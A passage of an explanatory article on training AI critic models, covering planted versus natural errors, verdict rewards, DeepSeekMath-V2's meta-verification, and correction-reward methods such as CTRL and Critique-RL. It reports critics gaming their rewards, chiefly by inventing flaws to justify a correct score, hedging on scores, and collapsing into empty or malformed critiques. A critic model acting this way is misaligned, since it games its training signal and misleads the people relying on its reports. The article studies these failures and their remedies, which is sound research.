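| Replace one digit at random | 96852 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace one digit with one at most 2 away | 95252 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Replace two neighbouring digits | 93752 | 20% | 40% |

They then trained a second version of each model. In 20% of its training examples, they inserted one to four errors and followed each wrong step with the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The model learned to write the sentence and the correction, but they excluded the wrong step from the loss, so training did not teach it to make the error.

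To test whether planted errors match real ones, the researchers took 100 multiplication workings in which the ordinary model had made an error and cut each one off just before the error. They sampled 10,000 planted errors for that step and looked for the model's actual error among them. They found it in 95.3% of cases for Qwen, 99.0% for gemma and 96.0% for Llama. These figures measure coverage, which is how often the injector can produce the error that the model made.

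Coverage did not lead to transfer from planted errors to natural ones. For the final test, Wu and colleagues cut off a worked solution right after its first error and let the second version of the model continue. On multiplication, gemma recognised 83% of planted errors but 20% of natural ones. On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of planted errors but 8% of natural ones. The exception was Qwen on multiplication, which recognised 100% of planted errors and 78% of natural ones. However, it corrected 99% of the planted errors and only 40% of the natural ones, and in a quarter of the cases where it failed to correct a natural error, it wrote the same wrong step again.

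Training with errors raised overall accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it added roughly 10 points for Qwen and Llama and none for gemma. Sudoku moves are much easier to check than to find, so the difficulty of checking a step can't fully explain the small gains.

Two details weaken the case that near-perfect coverage failed. The researchers report coverage only for multiplication, so the most dramatic fall, on Sudoku, may partly reflect planted errors that did not match. And coverage is a lenient measure. An error that the injector produces with probability $q$ turns up at least once in 10,000 draws with probability

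$$1 - (1-q)^{10{,}000},$$

which is already 95% for $q = 0.0003$. An error can count as covered even if the model hardly ever meets it in training.

Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how often the injector produced the model's exact error. The probability was above 15% for about 70% of Qwen's errors, but for only about 30% of gemma's. Qwen also kept far more of its ability to recognise errors. This suggests that matching the frequency of errors may help, but Qwen is a specialised mathematics model, and two models are too few to be sure.

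### Why the same error can be harder to catch in its natural setting

The injector chose its steps at random, whereas a model makes mistakes at the steps it finds difficult. Suppose a model gets 95% of steps right and learns to flag any step that differs from what it would have written. It will catch nearly every planted error, because a random wrong number almost always differs from its own answer, but it will miss all its natural errors, since those wrong numbers are its own answers.

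Training would do little to discourage this habit. Suppose the model gets 5% of steps wrong, and at those steps the injector produces the model's own wrong answer 15% of the time. Such cases make up 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75% of the planted errors, so the model can miss all of them and still score above 99%. The habit would explain why Qwen repeated its own wrong steps, but Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the models that recognised some natural errors can't have been following the rule strictly.

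Whether a critique is correct also depends on the surrounding code. ChatGPT's original file-access function checks the path with `startswith` and doesn't follow symbolic links, so a critic is right to warn about both links and similarly named directories. In the tampered version described earlier, the contractor puts the same `startswith` check into code that has already followed the links, so a warning about links would be false. A critic trained only on the tampered version could learn to leave out the link warning, which the original function needs.

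It is unclear how much of this applies to separate critics. Wu and colleagues studied models of about one billion parameters that checked their own work. A critic built from a different or stronger model should be less likely to accept the answering model's mistakes as correct. But CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, so they probably tended to miss some of the same errors, and CriticGPT still improved on natural bugs.

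The training methods also differed, as the small models imitated fixed corrections while CriticGPT learned from scores on its own critiques. Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain why reinforcement learning works better for self-correction, but they did not train a model that way for comparison. Their scoring was also strict, because a model had to announce the mistake in the very next step. In one example, Qwen missed an error at first but corrected one near the end of the working.

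The experiment suggests that showing an injector can produce a model's errors is not enough to show that a critic will learn to catch them. To show that, a developer needs to test the critic on answers the model got wrong by itself.

### Adding natural errors to the training data

Natural errors are scarcer than planted ones, so the practical question is how to use a few of them well. He and colleagues compared several ways of combining 150,000 or so planted bugs of each type with a few hundred real ones. In their full method, the classifier trains first on planted bugs and an equal amount of correct code, then on real bugs among a realistic amount of correct code. The counts below follow from the precision and recall they report:

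| Training data | Wrong variables found (of 336) | False alarms | Wrong operators found (of 491) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 119 | about 3,350 | 241 | about 2,250 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 127 | about 140 |
| Both, in a single phase | 81 | about 1,350 | 204 | about 1,370 |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs among mostly correct code | 21 | 38 | 29 | 79 |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs among mostly correct code | 46 | 25 | 216 | 197 |

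Simply mixing planted and real bugs worked poorly because the planted ones dominated what the classifier learned. There were 147,409 planted wrong-variable bugs and only 626 real ones. When trained on real bugs alone, the wrong-variable classifier had too few examples and never flagged anything.

The row with planted bugs in both phases separates the effect of the correct code from that of the real bugs. The correct code alone removed almost all the false alarms, but the classifiers then flagged so little that they missed most bugs. Using real bugs in the second phase more than doubled the number of wrong variables found and raised the number of wrong operators found from 29 to 216. The full method still found fewer wrong variables than training on planted bugs alone, because it flagged much less code. When He and colleagues varied how readily the classifiers flag code, the full method was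 clearly better overall.

They then scanned the latest versions of more than 1,000 open-source projects and inspected 100 wrong-variable warnings by hand. Fifty were real bugs, 10 pointed to poor code, and 40 were false alarms. A programmer could work with a tool whose warnings are false 40% of the time, unlike one that is wrong 97% of the time.

Recall fell at first as training included more of the real data from the second phase, and it began to recover only when training used roughly 16% to 32% of that data. A developer who tries the method with a few dozen natural errors might wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

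These classifiers only locate a wrong word and suggest a replacement, so a critic that writes explanations may respond differently. Results for models that repair code are mixed. Choi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to imitate correct repairs of bugs from all four of their sources. Its success rate rose from about 7% to between 10% and 11% on failed attempts, both its own and gpt-oss-20b's, but fell from 58.3% to 46.5% on bugs planted in correct solutions. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of generated bugs and bugs from the four sources improved its success on failed attempts by about as much or slightly more, without reducing its success on planted bugs. When they also trained the model that plants the bugs, it drifted towards unrealistic bugs unless they kept it close to real examples.

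A model's errors also change as it improves, so a fixed collection of natural errors goes out of date. Sonwane and colleagues note that a strong coding agent may eventually stop breaking things when it adds features, and suggest letting the model being trained produce the bugs itself. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a related method for training a model to repair software. When the model fails to fix a planted bug, its failed repair becomes a new bug for it to fix. The new bug contains a mistake that the current model made, and developers still have the original working code to compare it with.

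Critic developers could use failed revisions in the same way. The comparison would be less precise than with a single planted edit, because a failed revision may also change code that was already fine.

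## Is it enough to reward a critic for the right verdict?

A model's failed attempt comes without a description of what went wrong, but developers often know that it failed. A test suite, a known final answer or an expert's score provides a label for the whole answer, and training can reward the critic for agreeing with it. If $v$ is the critic's verdict and $v^*$ is the label, the simplest verdict reward is

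$$r = \mathbb{1}[v = v^*],$$

which is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Xi and colleagues use a verdict reward as the first stage of training their critic, and other groups use nothing else.

A reward for the right verdict is easy to compute because nobody has to read the critique. It also gives the critic feedback on almost every answer. Even if the critic guesses by coin flip, fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts will be all right or all wrong, which would leave GRPO no difference in reward to learn from.

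However, the reward doesn't depend on the critic's reasons. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the file-access function, whose label is "wrong". The first explains the prefix bug, the second objects to the read mode, and the third objects to the error messages. All three conclude that the function is wrong, while the fourth finds no problem. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives the first three an advantage of 0.58 each and the fourth −1.73. Training therefore strengthens the complaint about the read mode as much as the explanation of the bug.

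Including correct answers in the training set gives some protection against rewarding bad reasons. If the critic also rejects a sound function because of its read mode, it gets no reward. Over a balanced set of answers, good reasons get more reward than bad ones as long as they lead to the right verdict more often.

The signal is still noisy, especially for a weak critic. Suppose the critic finds the real flaw in a wrong answer with probability $f$, and otherwise calls the answer wrong anyway with probability $g$. The share of its rewarded critiques that found the flaw is

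$$\frac{f}{f + (1-f)g}.$$

With $g = 0.5$, this is 89% for a critic that finds 80% of flaws, but only 33% for one that finds 20%.

### Critics trained on test results

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, added verdict rewards to the training of models that write code. They had another model write solutions to 23,069 programming problems with tests. In 20% of the training examples, the model being trained judged one of these solutions and earned the reward above. In the other 80%, it wrote its own solution and was scored by the share of tests passed.

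They labelled a solution correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because slow tests sometimes time out even when the code is correct. With 30 tests, a solution can fail five and still be labelled correct. The file-access function fails only on similarly named directories, so it could easily be labelled correct, and a critic that found the bug would lose its reward.

Adding practice at judging to practice at writing code improved the models' coding. The smaller model averaged 44.8 on coding benchmarks before training, 45.7 after training only on writing code, and 47.2 after training on both. Training only on judging lowered its average to 44.5.

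These benchmarks measure the code, not the critiques. Only one test examined the model's verdicts. The model wrote ten solutions to each problem and then 64 critiques of each solution, and the researchers picked the solution that the most critiques called correct. This did not improve performance. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the model reasoning more carefully before it answers, not from an ability to judge its finished work.

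Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, trained a separate critic for coding agents. It reads the full record of an agent's attempt to resolve a software issue, writes an analysis and says whether the attempt succeeded. First, the critic imitated analyses of 10,390 attempts by GPT-5.5, which had compared a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue. Reinforcement learning on about 109,000 further attempts followed, with a reward of +1 if the verdict agreed with the tests and −1 otherwise. (Under GRPO, this has the same effect as 1 and 0.)

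The results on 43,445 held-out attempts were:

| Critic | Overall accuracy | Successful attempts accepted | Failed attempts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "success" | 66.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Before training | 56.6% | 85.4% | 0.3% |
| After imitation | 65.6% | 67.3% | 62.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 85.2% | 64.1% |

After imitation training, the critic was no more accurate overall than one that always outputs "success", but it had learned to recognise failures. The verdict reward then mainly taught it to stop rejecting good work, and it still accepted more than a third of the failed attempts. Hu and Chong have yet to examine whether its analyses are coherent and based on evidence, so only its verdicts are known to have improved.

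### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the invented flaw

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language have no tests to run. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), experts scored proofs that a DeepSeek model had written for contest problems. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or missing details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or critical gap gets 0. The researchers then trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to summarise a proof's problems and predict its score. If the expert's score is $s$ and the critic's is $s'$, the reward is

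$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that the output has the required format.

This gives partial credit for a near miss, but it rewards hedging. A critic that always answers 0.5 earns at least 0.5 every time. If the three scores are equally common, it averages 0.67, while a critic that always answers 0 or always answers 1 averages 0.5.

Shao and colleagues were more concerned that a critic can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing flaws to justify it. Suppose someone tries to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even by writing both numbers as $2k + 1$ and adding them to get $4k + 2$, which is even. An expert gives the proof 0 because it uses the same $k$ for both numbers, so it covers only the case where they are equal. A critic might object instead that $2k + 1$ leaves out negative odd numbers. This is false, because $k$ can be negative,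 but the critic still earns the full reward if it also gives the proof 0.

Their solution, meta-verification, adds a check on the critique itself:

1. They train an initial critic with the score reward.
2. Experts rate this critic's analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. They train a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings.
4. They train the critic further with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}},$$

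where $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the meta-verifier's rating. The critic also trains on the experts' ratings, so the finished model can do both jobs.

The rating depends mainly on whether the flaws that the critic reports are real. It is 0 if all of them are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If all are real, it is 1, or 0.5 if the wording is inaccurate or the score doesn't fit the flaws. For the proof about odd numbers, this gives:

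| The critic's analysis | Score given | $R_{\text{score}}$ | $R_{\text{meta}}$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof uses the same $k$ twice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It leaves out negative numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No problems | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row follows from the meta-verifier's instructions, which tell it to accept an analysis that reports no flaws, even if the proof is obviously wrong. This way, it only has to check claims and never has to search for errors. The omission is penalized through the score reward, which is multiplied by the meta-verifier's score, so the total is zero. If training averaged the two instead, reporting no flaws in a flawed proof would earn 0.5, and so would inventing a flaw. Even with multiplication, a critic that names only one of two fatal errors can earn the full reward, because its score is right and the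 flaw it reports is real.

With meta-verification, the average rating of the critic's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. If every faulty analysis was rated 0.5, the share of faulty analyses fell from 30% to 8%. If every one was rated 0, it fell from 15% to 4%. The critic's scores remained as accurate as before, so measuring only their accuracy would have missed this improvement.

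However, these ratings came from the trained meta-verifier, and the critic had been trained to score well with it. If the meta-verifier often misses a certain kind of invented flaw, the critic could have learned to write more of them, and the average rating would still have gone up. Ratings by experts who had no part in the training would be much stronger evidence.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the method works. Shao and colleagues used the critic's scores to train a model that writes proofs. With a great deal of computation, the model earned 118 of 120 points on the Putnam 2024 competition, according to expert graders. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its own proof. They also used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) uses DeepSeek's meta-verification instructions to create examples for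 supervised fine-tuning, but the finished system doesn't use them when solving problems.

### Do the reasons improve without a check?

Meta-verification would be unnecessary if rewarding correct verdicts also taught critics to reason soundly. In one experiment, it did to some extent. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems and judge each of its steps as it went. The critique reward depended only on the model's verdict on the final answer, but training applied that reward to every critique in the solution.

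With this reward, the model flagged 57.3% of its wrong steps, compared with 31.6% after similar training without it. It also accepted fewer of its correct steps, 85.1% instead of 93.9%. Being readier to object doesn't explain the whole gain. If the model trained without the reward had flagged extra steps at random until it accepted 85.1% of the correct ones, it would have caught only about 38% of the wrong ones. The reward therefore did improve the model's judgement of individual steps, although GPT-5-mini supplied the step labels and nobody scored the written explanations.

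In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues found the opposite in critics that choose between two answers. They compared a critic rewarded only for the right choice with one whose reward also depended on matching human reasons. The two earned almost the same reward for their choices throughout training. But the share of human reasons that the choice-only critic found fell from 25.1% before training to 21.1%, while the other critic's share rose to 37.2%.

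The rise is partly expected, since this measure is close to the reward. On creative writing, with different annotators, the measure rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. The fall is harder to dismiss, and it was larger on creative writing, where the choice-only critic dropped to 16.8%. Its reasons also became emptier, as the share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% to 62.0%.

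Wang and colleagues also used each critic as a reward model to train a language model, which scored 69.1% on a creative writing benchmark with the critic trained on reasons and 62.0% with the other. Rewarding only the reasons didn't work either, because the critic's choices no longer followed from them.

The results probably conflict because a shortcut to the right verdict is easier to find in some tasks than in others. A model working through a calculation can hardly tell whether the result is right without judging the steps, but a critic comparing two answers can often pick the better one from its style or level of detail.

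Rewarding only the verdict can also reinforce malformed critiques. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained critics on 20,904 proofs this way. Early in training, the critics sometimes repeated themselves or broke off with an abrupt verdict. Because a guess is right about half the time, training rewarded some of these outputs and made them more common. Once they became noticeable, the critics often degraded severely within five to ten updates.

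GRPO made this worse because it usually averages over the length of each output, so each word of a short critique has more influence on training. Accepting a proof takes fewer words than explaining a flaw. With this weighting, the critics' reasoning became short or almost empty, though the reward could still look normal. Giving every word equal weight led to rambling instead. Yang and colleagues combined the two weightings and used another language model to cancel the reward for malformed text. With these changes, their largest critic's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.4%. However, the added model checks only the writing, so a fluent critique with an invented flaw still earns the full reward.

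### Checking the reasons against known errors

If developers know which step is wrong, as they do when they planted the error, they can require the critic to name it. A critic that hasn't found the flaw then has to call the answer wrong and also guess the step. In a solution with ten steps, a random guess is right one time in ten, so $g$ in the earlier formula falls from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. For the weak critic that finds 20% of flaws, the share of rewarded critiques that found the flaw rises from 33% to 83%. Real guesses are better than random, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

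Naming the first wrong step isn't always the right test, though, because proofs by language models often contain a harmless slip before the error that ruins the argument. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore had experts annotate whole proofs. The experts listed the easily repairable errors, identified the first fatal one, and wrote an analysis with suggested corrections.

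They used these annotations in a successor to DeepSeek's meta-verification. Their meta-verifier, the open model gpt-oss-120b, compares the critic's output with the experts' annotation and rewards agreement on the verdict, the errors and the reasons. Because the annotation shows what the critic should have found, the meta-verifier can also penalize omissions. Its judgments matched those of human experts 96.7% of the time without special training. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that language models judge critiques better when given a human critique for comparison. However, the method needs detailed expert annotations, about 2,000 in this case.

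Kong and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time and tested each version on 94 held-out proofs, counting only the verdicts:

| Version of the critic | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
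| …with more annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| …and repaired, valid proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| …and eight checks that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |

Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns. Rewarding the reasons helped the critic reject flawed proofs, but the gain of 4.8 percentage points amounts to fewer than five proofs. Adding valid proofs to the training data made a much larger difference. A developer who cares only about verdicts may therefore gain more from balanced data than from checking the reasons. The table doesn't show whether the same is true for someone who wants to read the critiques.

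### When a correct verdict vouches for the critique

The benchmark part of *AdvancedMathBench* does measure both. Kong and colleagues had models judge 888 proofs and counted how many flawed ones they rejected, first by verdict alone and then only if the reasons also agreed with the experts' annotation:

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Rejected with adequate reasons | Correct rejections with inadequate reasons |
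|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 8% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. "Inadequate" includes incomplete reasons as well as false ones, so these figures don't measure how often a critic invents flaws. Checking the reasons hardly changed the results for valid proofs, where a critic that accepts the proof has little to explain.

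Claude Opus 4.8 missed most of the flawed proofs, but when it rejected one, its reasons were usually adequate. It also rarely rejected valid proofs. This fits the formula, in which a correct rejection is stronger evidence of adequate reasons when the critic has a low false alarm rate. But a low false alarm rate doesn't guarantee adequate reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected valid proofs almost as rarely, yet a fifth of its correct rejections had inadequate reasons.

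Wang and colleagues found that when models chose between two answers, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's were based on flawed critiques. Some of these critiques may have been valid, because they were judged against a human critique that could have missed a point the model made. When models solved mathematics problems, they very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. It is harder to guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, which can have any number of possible answers, than to guess which of two answers is right.

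A reward that works for training a solver may not work for training its critic, because a critic can more easily be right by luck. A solver is unlikely to guess that 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,405,629, but a critic checking that sum only has to say "right" or "wrong". Most developers would not train a solver on true-or-false questions for this reason, but rewarding a critic only for its verdict means training it only on such questions.

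A correct verdict is good evidence for the critique when the critic would have been unlikely to reach it without finding the error. Requiring the critic to name the faulty step makes guessing harder, and a balanced set of correct and incorrect answers keeps it from scoring well by rejecting everything. For code, the critic can also be asked for an input that makes the program fail. A critic could guess that the file-access function is wrong, but if it gives the input "/safedir_other/notes.txt", anyone can run the function and see whether the file opens.

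## Can a critique be rewarded by the correction it produces?

A failing input proves that an answer is wrong, but it doesn't show what to change. To encourage critiques that explain what to change, developers can use the correction reward, which the critic receives when the answering model's revision passes a test.

For a question $x$ and an answer $y$, the critic writes a critique $c$. The answering model, whose weights stay fixed, writes a revision $y'$, and the reward $R(y')$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training maximises

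$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y)}\big[s(c)\big],$$

where $s(c)$ is the probability that the revision passes after the answering model has read critique $c$. Since the answering model doesn't learn, the critic can raise this average only by writing critiques that the answering model can put to better use.

Unlike a verdict reward, a correction reward is therefore higher on average for a critique that explains the prefix bug than for one that complains about the read mode, if the explanation makes a correct revision more likely.

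### How CTRL trains a critic

Xie and colleagues call their method CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). They used the open coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the answering model and as the starting point for the critic, which they trained on 18,820 programming problems with tests. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions and a verdict.

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and the untrained model's critiques of its own programs rarely led to one. So Xie and colleagues first gave the model help that the finished critic would not have:

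1. The model writes a program, and a sandbox runs the tests on it.
2. The test result determines a hint. If every test passes, the hint recommends brief praise. If every test fails, it recommends starting again. If only some fail, it gives an input with the expected and actual outputs. If the program crashes, it gives the error and the code that raised it.
3. The model writes a critique with the hint in view, but must not mention the hint. The researchers discard critiques that do.
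4. Supervised fine-tuning trains the critic on these critiques with the hints removed.
5. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, the critic writes eight critiques of each program. The answering model revises the program once for each critique, and a critique earns 1 if its revision passes every test.

For the file-access function, the hint would contain the path "/safedir_other/notes.txt", the expected result (a refusal) and the actual result (the file opened). Without the hint, the critic has to generate such a path itself.

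### Two layers of chance

The reward is noisy because chance enters twice, once when the critic writes the critique and again when the answering model writes the revision.

Suppose half of the critic's critiques identify the bug and lead to a correct revision 40% of the time, while the other half miss it and lead to one 10% of the time. The variance of the reward splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathrm{Var}_c\big[s(c)\big] + \mathbb{E}_c\big[s(c)(1 - s(c))\big].$$

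Differences between critiques contribute 0.0225 to the variance of the reward, and chance in the answering model's output contributes 0.165, so only 12% of the variance comes from the critiques.

Averaging over $n$ revisions per critique divides the luck term by $n$. With eight revisions, the critiques would account for 52% of the variation. But eight critiques with eight revisions each means writing and testing 64 programs per answer, while CTRL uses only eight.

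### What the trained critic achieved

Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests, a collection of hard competition problems, without giving it any test results. The main measure is Pass@1, the share of problems that the final program solves. The last two columns are shares of all programs:

| Feedback before the revision | Pass@1 | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
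| None (first attempt only) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Critique by the untrained model | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| The same, written with test results in view | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Critic after supervised fine-tuning | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| The same, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

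After supervised fine-tuning, the critic's advice fixed more programs than the untrained model's advice did, but it also broke 38% of the programs that were already correct (3.03 percentage points out of 7.88%). Reinforcement learning cut that share to 11%, and the resulting critic did as well without test results as the untrained model did with them.

Reinforcement learning hardly improved the critic's verdicts. Their average F1 over passing and failing programs was 61.2 before training, 68.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 69.1 after reinforcement learning. The correction reward must therefore have worked mainly by improving the critic's advice. The revised programs also differed more from the originals than programs revised after self-critique did, and some became slow. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, 16.6% of the revised programs ran out of time, compared with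 10.5% of first attempts.

Xie and colleagues also paired the critic with GPT-4o, a stronger answering model that it had not trained with. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's Pass@1 rose from 20.61% to 23.03% after one round of critique and revision, and to 25.45% after five. This suggests a critic can help a model that is better at the task than it is. The results on LiveCodeBench are less encouraging. One round with the trained critic raised GPT-4o's Pass@1 from 32.32% to 33.39%, while critiques from the untrained Qwen model raised it to 35.36%.

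### How far can repeated rounds go?

The two-state model of critique and revision described earlier shows what further rounds could achieve. If a share $a_t$ of the answers is correct after round $t$, the next round gives

$$a_{t+1} = p_{cc}\,a_t + p_{cw}\,(1 - a_t).$$

If strong critiquing preserves 90% of correct answers and repairs 30% of wrong ones, the share of correct answers rises from 36% after one round to 51.6% after two and 61.0% after three. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the 75% limit by $p_{cc} - p_{cw} = 0.6$.

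In its first round on CodeContests, the trained critic preserved about 89% of correct programs, almost exactly the assumed value, but the answering model fixed only 5.1% of the wrong ones. With these rates, the limit would be 32%.

Even that is too optimistic. The model predicts 15.0% after two rounds, 17.8% after three and 22.0% after five, but the measured values were 14.18%, 15.15% and 16.24%. This is probably because the rates don't stay constant. The easiest mistakes are fixed first, which leaves harder problems for later rounds. The procedure also stops once the critic calls a program correct, so a wrong program that it accepts is never revised.

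### Critics that discourage change and critics that provoke it

Xi and colleagues found that correction rewards can produce lopsided critics. In preliminary experiments with the small model Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they tried three versions of the reward:

| First answer → revision | Correct revision | Improvement | Correction bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
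| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Critics rewarded for a correct revision or an improvement became conservative. They discouraged the answering model from changing anything, which protected correct answers but left most wrong ones in place. The correction bonus made critics aggressive, so they prompted more successful repairs but did not reduce the number of correct answers that revisions ruined.

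A conservative critic would recommend no changes to the faulty file-access function. An aggressive one would call for a new path check even in the correct version, and the answering model might then replace `commonpath` with `startswith`.

It's no accident that two of the rewards led to the same failure. The improvement reward is

$$r_\Delta = R(y') - R(y),$$

and for a fixed answer $y$, the term $R(y)$ is the same for every critique. Suppose the answer is right and one of four critiques leads to a wrong revision. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0 if training rewards the correct revision, and 0, 0, 0 and −1 if it rewards the improvement. After subtracting the mean, both give 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75. The two rewards therefore push the critic in the same direction, however different they look.

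The correction bonus equals the reward for a correct revision when the original answer is wrong, and a fifth of that reward when the original answer is right. Xi and colleagues train with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other critiques, so the bonus reduces the influence of right answers to a fifth. GRPO, a similar algorithm, also divides by the standard deviation within the group. That would cancel the factor, and all three rewards would train the critic identically.

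The relative weight of right and wrong answers in training could explain why the failures went in opposite directions. The answering model gets about two thirds of GSM8K right by itself. If training rewards correct revisions, right answers carry about twice as much weight as wrong ones, and the easiest way to earn the reward on a right answer is to say nothing needs changing. With the bonus, wrong answers carry about two and a half times as much weight as right ones.

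Xi and colleagues attribute both failures to poor verdicts. During training, each of the three rewards made the critic better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

### Rewarding the verdict as well

Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the critic trains only on a verdict reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned model it started from. In the second, it maximises

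$$R(y') + \beta_1\,\mathbb{1}[v = v^*] - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $v$ is its verdict and $v^*$ the true label. The KL penalty now keeps the critic close to the model from the end of the first stage, so that it doesn't lose its judgement while learning to give better advice.

They trained critics on three sets of mathematics problems and tested them on new problems from the same sets and on two other sets. The table shows the results when Qwen2.5-7B served as both the critic's base model and the answering model. Gains are in percentage points over having no critic:

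| Training of the critic | Average gain, familiar sets | Average gain, new sets | Correct verdicts, familiar sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1.76 | 1.90 | 71.9% |
| Correction reward with PPO | 3.92 | 2.15 | 71.9% |
| Correction reward with GRPO, as in CTRL | 5.13 | 3.25 | 75.5% |
| Two-stage Critique-RL | 9.02 | 5.70 | 84.6% |

The gains of 9.02 and 5.70 points are large, but the two-stage critic's advantage over CTRL's method is smaller, at 3.9 and 2.5 points. The advantage also varies a lot between subjects, and was less than one point on multiple-choice algebra problems.

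The order of the stages seems to matter less than the verdict reward itself. With Qwen2.5-3B on competition mathematics, the full method reached 48.6%. Skipping the first stage but keeping both rewards in the second gave 47.6%. Stopping after the first stage gave 45.9%, even though the verdicts had become much more accurate. In another comparison, replacing the reward for a correct revision with the reward for improvement lowered the score by 0.4 points on competition mathematics and 2.8 points on algebra. The two rewards should push the critic the same way, so these gaps give some idea of how much the results vary by chance.

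A developer could also skip the critic and train the answering model directly. When Xi and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning brought it to 49.8% on the competition problems, and training it to correct itself brought it to 56.5%. The fixed answering model with a trained critic reached 58.4%. A critique and a revision use extra computation, but the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached only 56.8% when it also used more, through a majority vote over 12 answers.

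In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used a similar combination to address the opposite problem. They first fine-tuned a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to imitate a stronger model. On the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, this raised the accuracy of the critic's verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of correct answers after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Some critiques reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, and others located an error but gave only vague advice on fixing it.

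Their reward adds a correction term to the verdict reward. If the answer is wrong and the critic says so, the critic also earns $\lambda$ times the share of $m$ revisions that turn out correct. It earns nothing extra for accepting a right answer. With $\lambda = 1$, a critic that expects half of the revisions to succeed does best to reject any answer it thinks is at least 40% likely to be wrong, so the reward slightly favours objecting.

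Because revisions are expensive, Tang and colleagues first trained with the verdict reward alone and added the correction reward afterwards. They measured the share of correct answers after one revision, using the critic's own base model as the answering model:

| Critic | Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | Qwen2.5-14B, Olympiad | R1-14B, AIME 2025 | R1-14B, Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 45.8% | 49.1% | 77.7% |
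| Imitation | 15.0% | 46.6% | 51.3% | 78.7% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 51.4% | 55.1% | 80.4% |
| Correction reward added | 21.2% | 55.7% | 56.3% | 80.3% |

The correction reward clearly helped the ordinary Qwen model, although some of the gain may come from the additional training. It did little for R1-14B, which had already been trained to reason at length and whose AIME 2024 score fell from 73.5% to 72.8%. The verdict reward accounted for the larger share of the improvement on AIME 2025 in both models.

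Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, propose using several revisions to correct for verdicts that are right by luck. A critique earns 0.7 for the right verdict. If $k$ of $n$ revisions are correct, it earns a further $0.7k/n$ if it called the answer wrong, or $0.1k/n$ if it called the answer right. A critique that guessed that the answer was wrong without finding the error should lead to fewer correct revisions and so earn less.

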